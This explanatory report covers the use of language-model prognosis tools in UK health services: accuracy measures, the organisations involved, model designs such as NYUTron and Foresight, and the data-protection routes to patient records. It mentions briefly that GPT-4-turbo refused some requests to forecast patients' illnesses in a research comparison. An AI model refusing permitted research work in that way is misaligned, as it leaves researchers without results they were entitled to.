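# Deploying language-model prognosis tools in the NHS and social care

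## Prognosis tools, language models and UK health and care services

A prognosis tool is software that estimates the chance or timing of a future health or care event for one person, such as death, a move into a care home or another emergency admission. Doctors have always made such estimates, and hospitals have long had simple scores to help. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work directly from the notes staff already write, so nobody has to pick out the relevant facts and enter them in a form.

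Hospitals may want to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. LACE, one of the older scores for this, is based on how long the patient stayed, how urgent the admission was, what other illnesses the patient has, and how often they visited an emergency department in the past six months. A language model would use the discharge note instead.

### Prediction, diagnosis and decision

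A diagnosis names what a patient has now, and a cardiologist who suspects heart failure can check with an ultrasound scan the same day. A prognosis, such as the risk of readmission within 30 days, cannot be checked until that period ends, and by then the patient's care may have changed the outcome. Suppose the tool flags a man as high risk, a nurse rings him on the second day and finds that he has stopped taking his tablets, and he stays well. The record will show a flagged patient who was not readmitted. This looks like a wrong prediction, but the flag may have prevented a readmission. A single outcome also cannot show whether a 30% risk estimate was right, because seven in ten people with that risk should not be readmitted.

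After predicting a patient's risk of readmission, a hospital still has to decide what to do. It could ring the patient, book a home visit, delay the discharge by a day or do nothing, depending on what would help, what the staff have time for and what the patient wants. The people at highest risk are not always those a phone call would help most. Someone close to death may have a very high risk that no call will change, while a woman at 15% who lives alone and has just started insulin might benefit a good deal from one. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested NYUTron, their readmission model, in a group of New York hospitals. The model made predictions from discharge notes as doctors signed them. The trial was non-interventional, so it measured how good the predictions were but could not show whether acting on them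 would keep anyone out of hospital.

### What a language model is and what it reads

A language model learns to predict the next item in a sequence, usually text. The items are *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, so "readmission" might become "re" and "admission". In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a stretch of text. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions of tokens. After "the patient was short of", a model trained on clinical notes will put most of its probability on "breath". To predict well, the model has to learn a lot about which drugs go with which illnesses and what tends to follow what.

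Training methods vary. Jiang and colleagues trained their model to fill in words hidden at random in 7.25 million clinical notes. Foresight, described in King's College London's *AI to predict healthcare needs*, learns from a patient's past medical events, rather than from words alone, to predict what happens next.

To estimate a patient's risk of readmission, the model still needs *fine-tuning*, which is further training on data from the task at hand. Here the data would be old discharge notes, each labelled yes or no for whether the patient came back within 30 days. After fine-tuning, the model takes a new note and returns a risk between 0 and 1. The labels matter as much as the notes. If a patient went back to a different hospital, the first hospital's records may wrongly label him "no", and the model will learn from that wrong label.

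The notes come from the *electronic health record*, the digital record of a patient's care. It holds coded entries (a standard code for "heart failure", with a date), measurements such as blood pressure and blood test results, and free text. A nurse might write in the free text that a patient lives alone and can't manage the stairs. Such details are relevant to the risk of readmission but often have no code.

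A prognosis tool can use only the parts of a patient's record that reach it. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used an extract covering the GP entries, medicines and hospital episodes of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. Those with any GP entry had an average of 1,010 events each, with a median of 666. The extract contained no free text, so a model trained on hospital notes would have no similar text to work from.

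### Measuring how good the predictions are

A risk becomes a flag when someone sets a *threshold*, the predicted risk above which the tool marks a person for action. Suppose the hospital sets it at 15%. Of the 1,000 patients who leave this week, 100 come back within 30 days, and the week turns out like this (the figures are invented to keep the sums easy):

| | Came back | Did not come back | Total |
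|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people who had the event whom the tool flagged, here 60 of the 100 who came back, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of people who did not have the event whom the tool did not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who went on to have the event, here 60 of 240, or 25%. This last figure matters to the nurse who makes the follow-up calls, because three of every four calls go to someone who was not going to come back.

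Raising the threshold to 30% might cut the number of people flagged to 80, of whom 32 come back. Positive predictive value would rise to 40% and sensitivity would fall to 32%, although the model is unchanged. A supplier who quotes sensitivity without the threshold has therefore told the hospital very little. The right threshold depends partly on how many calls the nurses can make.

Two further measures assess the predicted risks themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. *Discrimination* is how well the tool ranks people who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC. An AUROC of 0.8 means that, if one patient who had the event and one who did not are picked at random, there is about an 80% chance that the tool gave the first patient the higher risk. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score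 1.

*Calibration* is whether predicted risks match observed rates, so that of 100 people given a 20% risk, about 20 return to hospital. A tool can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but people whose real risk is 20% are now given 10%, and a threshold of 15% misses them. Ranking is enough if a hospital only wants a list of its 50 highest-risk patients, but calibration matters more if a doctor is going to tell a patient the number.

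Positive predictive value has a trap of its own, because it depends on how common the event is. Jiang and colleagues compared NYUTron with six doctors on 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who came back. The model caught 82% of the returning patients and the median doctor 50%, and each wrongly flagged 11% of the others. With more than half the sample coming back, those rates would make about nine in ten of the model's flags correct. Carry the same rates over to the hospital's 1,000 patients, of whom only 100 return, and the model flags 82 of them along with about 100 people who stay away. Now fewer than half the flags are correct. (Twenty cases is also a very small test. One returning patient more or less moves the sensitivity by nine points.)

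### Who does what

A hospital in England that wants a language-model prognosis tool will deal with many bodies, most of which have no counterpart with the same powers in the rest of the UK.

| Body | What it does | Its part in the readmission case |
|---|---|---|
| NHS trusts | Run hospitals, mental health, ambulance and many community services in England | The trust holds the records, buys or builds the tool and answers for its use |
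| GP practices | Provide general medical care, mostly as independent businesses under NHS contract | Receive the discharge letter and often the follow-up work |
| Integrated care boards | Plan and pay for most NHS services in their area | May fund the calls or home visits that a flag leads to |
| NHS England | Oversees the NHS in England, funds the boards, and runs national data and digital systems | Sets national rules for health IT |
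| Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) | The government department for health, due to absorb NHS England | Sets policy and would inherit those rules |
| Health services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | Run separately under each devolved government | A Scottish or Welsh hospital answers to a health board; in Northern Ireland, trusts provide both health and social care |
| Councils | Arrange adult social care in England, Scotland and Wales, and pay for part of it | Organise home care for some of the patients |
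| Private care providers | Run most care homes and home care, alongside charities | Look after some patients once they leave |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Regulates medical devices in the UK, including some software | Enforces device law if the tool counts as a device |
| National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) | Judges whether treatments and technologies are worth using in the NHS | Sets out the evidence that a buyer should look for |
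| Care Quality Commission | Registers and inspects health and adult social care providers in England | Can ask how the trust keeps the tool safe |
| Information Commissioner | Enforces data protection law across the UK | Can act if the trust misuses patient records |

The government's Health Bill would abolish NHS England and move its work to DHSC or the integrated care boards. The aim is to end what The King's Fund's *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)* (2026) calls the "two centres", with local services taking instructions from both. The Bill is not yet law. It reached the House of Lords on 9 September 2026, and UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) lists amendment papers for its committee stage up to 24 November. In May, Hill Dickinson's *Health Bill released* (2026) gave April 2027 as the target for passing it. Until the Bill passes, NHS England keeps its powers,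 and projects that need its approval or data still have to go to it.

Explanations of the Bill from the spring are now partly out of date. Revisions to DHSC's *Health Bill* (2026) up to 12 November show that ministers have dropped their plans to abolish Healthwatch, which gathers patients' views, and to end the separate status of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates safety incidents. The transfer of NHS England's data and digital functions to DHSC matters more for prognosis tools, since many of them will need national data or have to meet national IT standards.

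England has had 36 integrated care boards since 1 April 2026, according to NHS England's *Integrated care boards in England*, after a reorganisation abolished 12 and created six. The Bill would make the boards formally responsible for commissioning GP services, though DHSC acknowledges that NHS England has already delegated that work to them. Staffing may be the more practical worry, because the boards are required to halve their headcount, according to The King's Fund. A trust that hopes its board will pay for follow-up calls may find that few staff have time to consider it.

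The rules on medical devices are also changing. Papers for the same Bill include an impact assessment of a new licensing regime for these devices. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, reported in September 2026.

### How far use has got

As of early December 2026, no language-model prognosis tool appears to be in routine use in the UK. NHS staff mostly use language models for writing. Horton's *Oracle rolls out clinical AI note taking tool across NHS* (2026) reported that Oracle had put its note-taking software on general sale to the NHS after pilots at several trusts, and a tool that drafts discharge summaries is live at Chelsea and Westminster, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026). In June, TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026) reported a completed pilot of a model that sorts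 patients' online requests to their GP. Prognosis models have stayed in research. The best-known British example is Foresight, which its developers tested on past records, including those of two London trusts. King's College London's *Researchers investigate ability of their new AI tool to predict medical events* (2024) reported that the patient's next disorder was among the model's ten forecasts 68% of the time at one trust and 76% at the other. This is a respectable result for a research model, but it is far from a calibrated 30-day risk that a ward could act on. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* noted that a later pilot on national data was restricted to Covid-19 research. NHS England paused that pilot in 2025.

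## Choosing the kind of model

A hospital can get a readmission risk from a language model in four ways. It can give a patient's record to a general model and ask for a number. It can fine-tune a model on its own clinical notes. It can take a model trained on sequences of coded events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and work out the risk from the events the model predicts next. Or it can use a language model to turn each record into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and train a simple classifier on those. Two tools that both show a 20% risk may deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how they produced it.

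### Prompting a general model

This design is the quickest to set up because the hospital does not train a model. Staff put the discharge note, or the coded record written out as sentences, into a prompt and ask for the chance of readmission within 30 days. The model generates its estimate, such as "20%", one token at a time, like any other text.

Ordinary training does not check a language model's written estimate, such as a "20% risk of readmission", against what happened to similar patients. The model learns which figures tend to appear in text about readmission, and many of those are published averages. Its estimate may therefore be reasonable for a typical patient but far off for a particular one. The estimates may also be badly calibrated even where they rank patients fairly well by risk.

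Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, measured the problem on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. They cut off each admission's notes at a random point. A model separate from the one being tested then wrote yes-or-no questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and used the later notes to determine the correct answers. With prompting alone, gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 120 billion *parameters* (adjustable internal numbers), reached an AUROC of 0.70 on 500 test questions. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, was nearly 13 percentage points.

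The paper also reported the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The prompted model scored 0.1994, while predicting 24.8% for every question scored 0.1996. The model had a slight ability to rank patients, but its probabilities were barely better than a fixed guess.

GPT-5, a stronger general model, did much better when prompted with the same records, with an AUROC of 0.795 and a calibration error of about 4 points. Prompting therefore does not always give poor calibration, so a hospital has to measure it for the model it plans to use. Prompting looks most attractive when there is little training data. Zhu, Gao and Wang found that, on coded records, specialised models do best when data are plentiful, while prompted models often beat conventional ones when data are scarce.

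### Fine-tuning on clinical notes

Fine-tuning fits the model's risk estimate to outcomes, because the labels record whether each patient came back. A small final layer converts the model's internal state into this estimate.

NYUTron, the New York readmission model, is the fullest example. Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 4.1 billion words of notes, covering 387,144 patients at four hospitals between 2011 and 2020, then fine-tuned it separately for five tasks. It has 109 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They compared it with gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, using the same inputs as older scores. For readmission, those were the four LACE items.

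| Task | Note used | AUROC on later patients | Reported gain over the older facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death during the hospital stay | Admission | 0.949 | 7.4% |
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge | 0.799 | 5.4% |
| Length of stay, in four bands | Admission | 0.787 | 12.3% |
| Insurer's refusal to pay | Admission | 0.872 | 14.7% |
| Burden of other illnesses, where codes are missing | Admission | 0.894 | No comparison |

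The AUROC for predicting readmission fell as the test became more realistic. It was 0.84 on notes picked at random from the same years as the training data, 0.80 on notes from later months, and 0.787 in the live trial from January to April 2022. In that trial, patients were readmitted within 30 days after 3,271 of 29,286 discharges, and the model identified 2,692 (82%) of these cases.

That result is less impressive given the number of flags. Only 20.6% of them were correct, which implies about 13,000 flags, or 45% of everybody who went home. No ward can phone nearly half its patients. In the small comparison with six doctors, NYUTron wrongly flagged 11% of the patients who stayed out of hospital, but the live figures imply about 40%.

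Six doctors then reviewed 100 of the correctly flagged readmissions. Of these, 39 were planned, and the panel judged only 27 preventable at the time of discharge. The average predicted risk was 82% for the planned readmissions and 32% for the unplanned ones, so the model tended to give higher risks to patients the hospital already expected back. If those 100 cases are typical, about one flag in 18 was for a preventable readmission. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of calls but tend to keep the planned readmissions and drop the unplanned ones. A trust copying this design should remove planned readmissions from the label before training a model.

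The design also needs a lot of labelled notes. With 1,000 examples, NYUTron did about as well as the LACE-based model, but it needed around 10,000 to reach an AUROC of 0.75. A model of the same type without the earlier training on text needed 100,000 to do the same. Fine-tuning on a hospital's own notes always worked better than fine-tuning on another hospital's, even between Manhattan and Brooklyn sites of the same organisation. Performance varied by department, by patient group and from month to month. Jiang and colleagues advise groups with limited computing power to fine-tune an existing model locally, preferably one trained on clinical text.

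Fine-tuning can also improve a probability that the model writes out in words. Turtel and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write four answers to each training question and rewarded each answer with a *log score*. If the event happened, the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given it, which is −0.11 for 90%, −0.69 for 50% and −2.30 for 10%. If it did not happen, the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to no event. This rule penalises confident mistakes heavily, and over many questions the model scores best by stating the true chance. The calibration error fell from 13 points to 4, and the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.80.

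That is a real improvement on the starting model, but GPT-5 did practically as well without fine-tuning. The test was also small, since 500 questions at about ten per admission would cover roughly 50 admissions. The authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software ran the training, and a model both wrote the questions and marked the answers. MIMIC-III's terms limit the resulting model to research. The study supports the training method, but it doesn't provide a tool that hospitals can use.

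### Predicting the next event

A model of this type treats a patient's history as a sentence in which the words are medical events. Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues built the first version of Foresight, described in *Foresight* (2022). They used software to find medical terms in free-text records and link each to a code in SNOMED CT, the NHS's standard clinical vocabulary. They dropped negated terms (such as "no chest pain") and kept a term only if it appeared at least twice for that patient, to filter out extraction errors. They put the codes in date order, added age, sex and ethnicity, and trained a GPT-2-type model to predict each code from the ones before it. The records covered 811,336 patients at King's College Hospital, South London and Maudsley (a mental health trust) and the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-III.

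The model outputs a probability for every code that could come next. To turn these into a 30-day risk, a developer could have the model generate several hundred possible futures for the same patient and calculate the share in which the event happens within 30 days. This requires a model that records how much time passes. The 2022 timelines marked the break between one day's entries and the next, and changes in the patient's age, but not how many days had passed.

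The headline results, 68% at King's College Hospital and 76% at South London and Maudsley, rely on a lenient scoring rule. A forecast of a disorder new to the patient counted as correct if any of ten candidates appeared in the record within 30 days. With a single candidate, precision (the share of forecasts that were right) dropped to 30% and 34%, and recall (sensitivity) to 21% and 24%. Disorders the patient had already had were much easier to forecast, with about 80% precision from a single candidate. Five clinicians judged the top forecast relevant in 97% of 34 invented cases, but they scored forecasts on relevance rather than correctness because they often disagreed about which one was right.

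Kraljevic and colleagues warned against using the model for clinical decisions in that form. It learned what doctors did in the past, which may differ from current guidelines, and its hospital records under-represent people treated only by GPs. It also forecasts common conditions ahead of urgent ones. In their example, an elderly patient's timeline ends in crushing central chest pain and the model forecasts cataracts.

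In *Large Language Models for Medical Forecasting*, Kraljevic, Au Yeung and colleagues (2024) built Foresight 2 from two general language models with 7 billion parameters each. They kept the sentence around every medical term, which preserved details such as the severity of hypertension, and added markers for the time between events. They trained only on MIMIC-III. When only the top prediction counted, the better version reached 69% precision and 62% recall for new disorders, against 46% and 25% for the original Foresight on the same data. Removing the surrounding text cut performance by about 40%, which is good evidence that the wording of notes carries information that codes lose.

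Foresight 2's developers also asked it for five disorders each patient was likely to develop in the coming month. At least one was right for 90% of 535 patients, against 65% for GPT-4-turbo, a general model that is now old. GPT-4-turbo returned forecasts for only 472 of the patients, because it refused some requests and some records were too long. But the test included only patients who went on to have at least five new disorders recorded in that month. It therefore measures how well the model can name the illnesses of someone who is about to become very ill, but not how well it can predict who that will be, which a ward needs to know. The developers state that Foresight 2 is not yet suitable as a medical device.

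### Turning the record into numbers

An embedding model converts text into several thousand numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The hospital leaves the language model as it is and trains only a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Because the hospital fits those weights to its own outcomes, the probability partly reflects local rates, unlike one obtained by prompting a language model.

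In *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) wrote out coded records as plain lists of descriptions and put them through an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. They compared it with CLMBR-T-Base, a specialised model trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, and with gradient boosting on simple counts of what each record contained. The comparison covered 15 tasks and 6,739 Stanford patients. As an outside test, they then predicted death, hospitalisation and 23 diseases in 387,464 participants of UK Biobank, a large British research study, after retraining the small classifiers on Biobank data. The main AUROCs stand after the *Author Correction* published in October (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026).

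| Model | Stanford, all tasks | Stanford: readmission, long stay, move to intensive care | UK Biobank, all tasks | UK Biobank: hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and logistic regression | 0.769 | 0.797 | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Specialised record model | 0.769 | 0.824 | 0.736 | 0.689 |
| Counts and gradient boosting | 0.777 | 0.824 | 0.708 | 0.709 |

The embedding performed best overall on the British data, partly because it works from descriptions and can handle codes it has never seen, whereas the specialised model had no entry for 84% of the codes there. But plain counts did better for hospitalisation, the outcome closest to what a trust would want to predict. They also did better on the Stanford group of outcomes that includes readmission, although those differences were within statistical uncertainty.

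Embeddings helped most with very little data. When each Stanford task had only a handful of training examples, they did clearly better than counts on eight of the 15 tasks and worse on none. With a few dozen examples, they did better on one task and worse on two. The embedding method took nearly 22 hours to process the Stanford records, while the specialised model took six minutes. The embedding method also kept only the latest entry for each code, so it could not distinguish a kidney test result that had worsened over five years from one that had always been poor.

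### Predicting when, as well as whether

A *time-to-event* model, also called a survival model, is used for questions about time, such as how long a woman with lung cancer is likely to live or when a man with dementia will need a care home. It produces a curve showing the chance that the event has not yet happened at each point in time. One common method splits time into steps. If the risk of death is 10% in the first year, and 20% in the second for those who survived the first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

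A hospital doesn't know how long every patient lived. One patient died 14 months after diagnosis, another was alive at three years when the hospital collected the data, and a third moved abroad after eight months. The last two are *censored*, meaning that the hospital knows only that they lived at least that long. Leaving censored patients out makes a model's predictions too pessimistic, because people who died are then overrepresented in its training data, while counting them as survivors makes the predictions too optimistic. A survival model counts the patient who moved abroad among those at risk for eight months and leaves him out of the calculation after that, which a yes-or-no classifier can't do.

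In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) tested how well prompting works for such questions. They turned the records of American patients with one of five kinds of cancer into short paragraphs and asked GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, for each patient's chance of survival at 21 points over ten years. They compared its answers with those of random survival forests, which are large sets of decision trees that can learn from censored patients. They trained a separate forest for each cancer in each of two patient groups.

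The prompted model and the forest often had similar average errors. For lung cancer in the first group, the prompted model was out by 2.35 years and the forest by 2.16. But the mean recorded survival of those patients was 2.5 years, so neither model's estimate is much help to somebody asking how long they have. The prompted model ranked patients less well than the forest for every cancer in both groups. For prostate cancer in the first group, it had a smaller average error (5.5 years against 6.6) but a lower concordance, the survival equivalent of the AUROC (0.75 against 0.82). The prompted model also tended to underestimate survival at longer horizons.

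Calibration was mostly poor. According to the paper's results section, the prompted model failed the calibration test for every cancer in both groups, but the discussion makes exceptions for colorectal and prostate cancer in the second group. Either way, a doctor shouldn't read those curves out to a patient. When the same prompts were run three times, a patient's predicted survival typically varied by 0.23 years (nearly three months), though results for whole groups hardly changed.

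*Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models* (Gögl and Yau, 2025) compared two sources of a survival probability within a single model small enough for a hospital to run itself. A survival layer learned from patients' actual outcomes, including those of censored patients. Separately, the model learned to write a three-year survival percentage by imitating a larger model. On 8,902 cancer samples, using only pathology reports and basic patient details, the survival layer reached a concordance of 0.729 and the written percentages 0.621. With a different kind of survival layer, the gap was smaller, at 0.673 against 0.637. The larger model's own written percentages reached 0.746, so size helps with ranking patients. It is still safer to take the probability from a part of the model that has learned from real outcomes, and to use the written text to explain it.

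### What a language model adds to a conventional score

GP systems in the UK already calculate prognostic scores. QRISK estimates the ten-year chance of a heart attack or stroke from facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The electronic frailty index counts how many of 36 possible problems appear in an older person's GP record. A doctor can see which item raised either score, and the same entries always give the same score. None of the studies described here tested a language model against QRISK or the frailty index. The nearest evidence is older work cited by Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, in which GPT-4 ranked people for ten-year cardiovascular risk about as well as existing scores. They also cite another group that found poor calibration on the same task.

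Advocates argue that a language model can use staff's written notes and predict many outcomes from one starting point, without the hospital having to prepare a separate table of data for each. In UCLA Health's *AI model converts hospital records into text for better emergency care decisions*, the researcher Simon Lee called an approach of this kind "more portable and adaptable than existing healthcare AI systems". The results from UK Biobank support the claim about portability, as does *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned the same models for three tasks, using notes combined with measurements written out as text. On deaths in intensive care, its best models reached an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.90 for a purpose-built system that combined notes and measurements.

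The sceptics' strongest evidence also comes from the same study. For predicting the failure of a transplanted kidney within 360 days, the fine-tuned models reached 0.90 and an existing gradient-boosting system reached 0.89. The language models scored between 0.86 and 0.88 on the measurements alone, so the notes helped, but hardly enough to justify replacing a system that the clinic's doctors already know. The study measured ranking and classification but not calibration, so it can't show which system's percentages were more accurate.

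A language model's measured gain also depends on the model it is compared with. NYUTron used the whole discharge note and outperformed a model that used only the four LACE items. Hegselmann and colleagues gave their conventional model everything in the coded record, and it matched or beat the language model on most Stanford tasks. A supplier who quotes a gain should be able to show it against a conventional model trained on the same patients with all their coded data.

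The drawbacks of language models are easier to establish. They need far more computing, their answers can vary between runs if they generate text, and nobody can trace a prediction to a short list of causes. Foresight's web page highlighted the earlier events that weighed most in a forecast, which helps a doctor spot an implausible one, but the doctor still can't work out the forecast by hand as with a simple score. Scores such as QRISK need large-scale calibration and continual work to add new variables, as Kraljevic and colleagues point out, but a language model needs calibrating too, and on more outcomes.

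On this evidence, a language model is the better choice where the useful facts are in the notes or where sites code their records differently, but not where one outcome matters and the coded data are good. Whichever kind of model a trust picks, it will have to test the tool on its own patients and may need to recalibrate it.

| Outcome | Data held | Staff skills | Preferred design |
|---|---|---|---|
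| Ten-year heart and stroke risk, or frailty | Coded GP records | No data specialists | Existing score (QRISK or the frailty index) |
| Emergency admission or readmission | Good coded data with thousands of known outcomes, few usable notes | An analyst who can fit and check a standard model | Gradient boosting on counts, with no language model |
| Unplanned readmission | At least 10,000 labelled discharge notes | A machine-learning team with suitable computers | Model fine-tuned on notes, with a conventional model beside it for comparison |
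| Several outcomes across sites that code differently | Coded records, few known outcomes per task | An analyst, with some engineering help | Embedding and logistic regression |
| Length of survival in cancer | Follow-up dates, including censored patients | A statistician who knows survival methods | Random survival forest, or a language model with a trained survival layer if reports add information |
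| Which illnesses may follow, for research or planning | Long histories for hundreds of thousands of people | A university research group | Next-event model, kept away from decisions about individuals |
| A rare outcome with almost no past cases | A few records | Clinicians and one technical lead | Prompted general model, for research only until there are enough cases to test it |

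## Getting lawful access to patient records

Nearly all the patients in the 10,000 or so discharge notes used to fine-tune a readmission model went home long ago. Training the model does not help with their own care, and few of them will have expected their notes to be used this way. Before anyone opens the notes, a trust in England must therefore define the purpose, find a legal basis under data protection law and a separate one under the duty of confidentiality, assess the risks, apply the opt-outs and agree who controls the data. Purpose comes first because every later step depends on it.

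### Fixing the purpose

Direct care means looking after the person whose record is being used. A doctor who runs a finished tool on a patient she is about to discharge is giving direct care. A team that trains the tool on the records of 10,000 earlier patients is not caring for any of them, so its work usually counts as research or service planning, which the permission to use records for direct care does not cover.

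In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, passed patient records to DeepMind, Google's AI company, to test an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The trust treated the transfer as direct care, although most of the patients had no kidney injury. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled that the deal "failed to comply with data protection law", according to The Verge's *Google's DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*.

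Access can also depend on whether a project is research or service evaluation. In June 2025 Leeds Teaching Hospitals asked NHS England for national data on deaths after a heart-valve procedure. The application called the work research, but NHS England's assessment form called it service evaluation. The panel that advises on such requests would not support the application until this was settled because, according to its minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the answer could change the legal basis, the need for ethics review and whether opt-outs applied.

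| | Direct care | Service planning or evaluation | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Running the finished tool on your own patient | Estimating how many follow-up calls a trust will need | Training a model that other hospitals may use |
| Usual condition for using health data | Providing care | Managing health services | Scientific research |
| Usual answer to confidentiality | Implied consent | Anonymised data, explicit consent or section 251 approval | Anonymised data, explicit consent or section 251 approval |
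| National opt-out | Does not apply | Applies to data used under section 251 | Applies to data used under section 251 |
| Ethics review | No | Not usually | Usually |

### Two separate permissions

The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, requires a lawful basis under Article 6 for any use of personal data and a further condition under Article 9 for sensitive data, including health data. NHS bodies can usually satisfy Article 6 by relying on their public tasks.

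The duty of confidentiality comes from common law. A doctor may not share what a patient has told her unless the patient agrees, the law requires or permits it, or there is an overriding public interest. Patients who accept a referral expect the specialist to see their notes, so their agreement to sharing for direct care is implied. That implied agreement does not cover model training. When asking thousands of former patients is impracticable and anonymised data would not be enough, a team in England or Wales can apply under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 to use confidential records without consent. The Health Research Authority decides research applications and the Health Secretary decides the others, both on the advice of the Confidentiality Advisory Group. Scotland has its own Public Benefit and Privacy Panel.

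Data protection rules on reusing personal data became looser in February 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, organisations now have much more latitude to reuse personal data for AI training. The benefit to the NHS is limited, because the duty of confidentiality and the conditions attached to particular datasets have not changed.

### Risk assessment, opt-outs and control

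A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) sets out what data a project will use, why it needs them, what could go wrong for patients and what the team will do about it. The law requires one before any high-risk use of personal data, and training AI on large numbers of health records will almost always count as high-risk. Even large organisations can be late completing one. Minutes published by NHS England (2026) listed the DPIA for its AI discharge-summary tool as outstanding in January because of the project's complexity and pressure on resources over Christmas.

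Patients in England have two opt-outs. A *type 1 opt-out*, registered with the GP practice, stops the GP record from leaving the practice for anything except care. The *national data opt-out* covers confidential information held by any health or adult social care body, when somebody wants it for research or planning. Both have large gaps:

- Neither stops a doctor from running a prognosis tool on the patient's own record.
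- A type 1 opt-out does not cover hospital records, so a woman who registered only that one may still have her admissions in a training set.
- The national opt-out does not apply to anonymised data, to studies the patient has joined or where the law requires disclosure.

The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is legally responsible for that use. A *processor* uses the data only on the controller's instructions. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each GP practice controls its own patients' records. A hospital that wants GP data for training therefore has to get the practices' agreement or find a legal route that binds them. A cloud company that only stores discharge notes is a processor. If it also uses them to improve a product for other customers, it is using them for its own purpose and becomes a controller.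 Contracts should specify whether the company is acting as a controller or a processor.

National data usually come with a further condition about where they are analysed. A *secure data environment* is a controlled computer system in which approved people analyse health data without taking it away. A government policy, quoted in the 23 October 2025 minutes of NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, makes these environments the "default route" to NHS data for research and outside users, with "extremely limited" instances of data being sent elsewhere. A university or company should therefore expect to work inside one, though a trust analysing its own records on its own systems is in a different position.

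A model trained in a secure environment is itself an output, and the staff who check outputs can review a table of averages far more easily than a model's millions of internal numbers. No ward can use the model unless the controller agrees to release it.

### Foresight England

Foresight England was a national version of the next-event model that researchers had tried at two London trusts. A team from University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's secure data environment on de-identified records of about 57 million people. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records contained more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including admissions, diagnoses, procedures and medicines. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing but could not see the data or the model.

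Some of the data came from GP records. In 2020 the NHS began collecting coded GP histories from across England for COVID-19 purposes only. A research consortium coordinated by the British Heart Foundation (BHF) Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), had an agreement to use these records to study COVID-19 alongside other conditions. Sixteen universities were named as data controllers. Foresight was one project under that agreement.

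The researchers announced the pilot on 7 May 2025. In *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the British Heart Foundation said that the model could identify high-risk groups early enough to save lives, and that it was restricted to COVID-related research. On 29 May, the joint GP IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England. According to slides by Simon Ellershaw, one of the researchers, the committee recommended that NHS England refer itself to the ICO and pause the project meanwhile. NHS England paused it within a week, and its data protection officer began a review.

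The committee's complaint was more about permission than technology. David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known the COVID data was being used to train an AI model, and that it was unclear whether the correct processes had been followed. The RCGP (2025) was worried about data "being used beyond its scope". NHS England replied that approved researchers had worked under a valid agreement, that nobody could access the data from outside the environment, and that NHS staff checked every result before it left (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). It added that the GP Profession Advisory Group, which includes BMA and RCGP members, had reviewed the agreement.

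The GP group had reviewed the agreement, but apparently not its use for Foresight. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* minutes for 12 June 2025 list only two reviews by the group, in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the patient-privacy campaign group medConfidential. medConfidential also argued that HDR UK's own board had approved projects that should have gone through NHS England's normal review.

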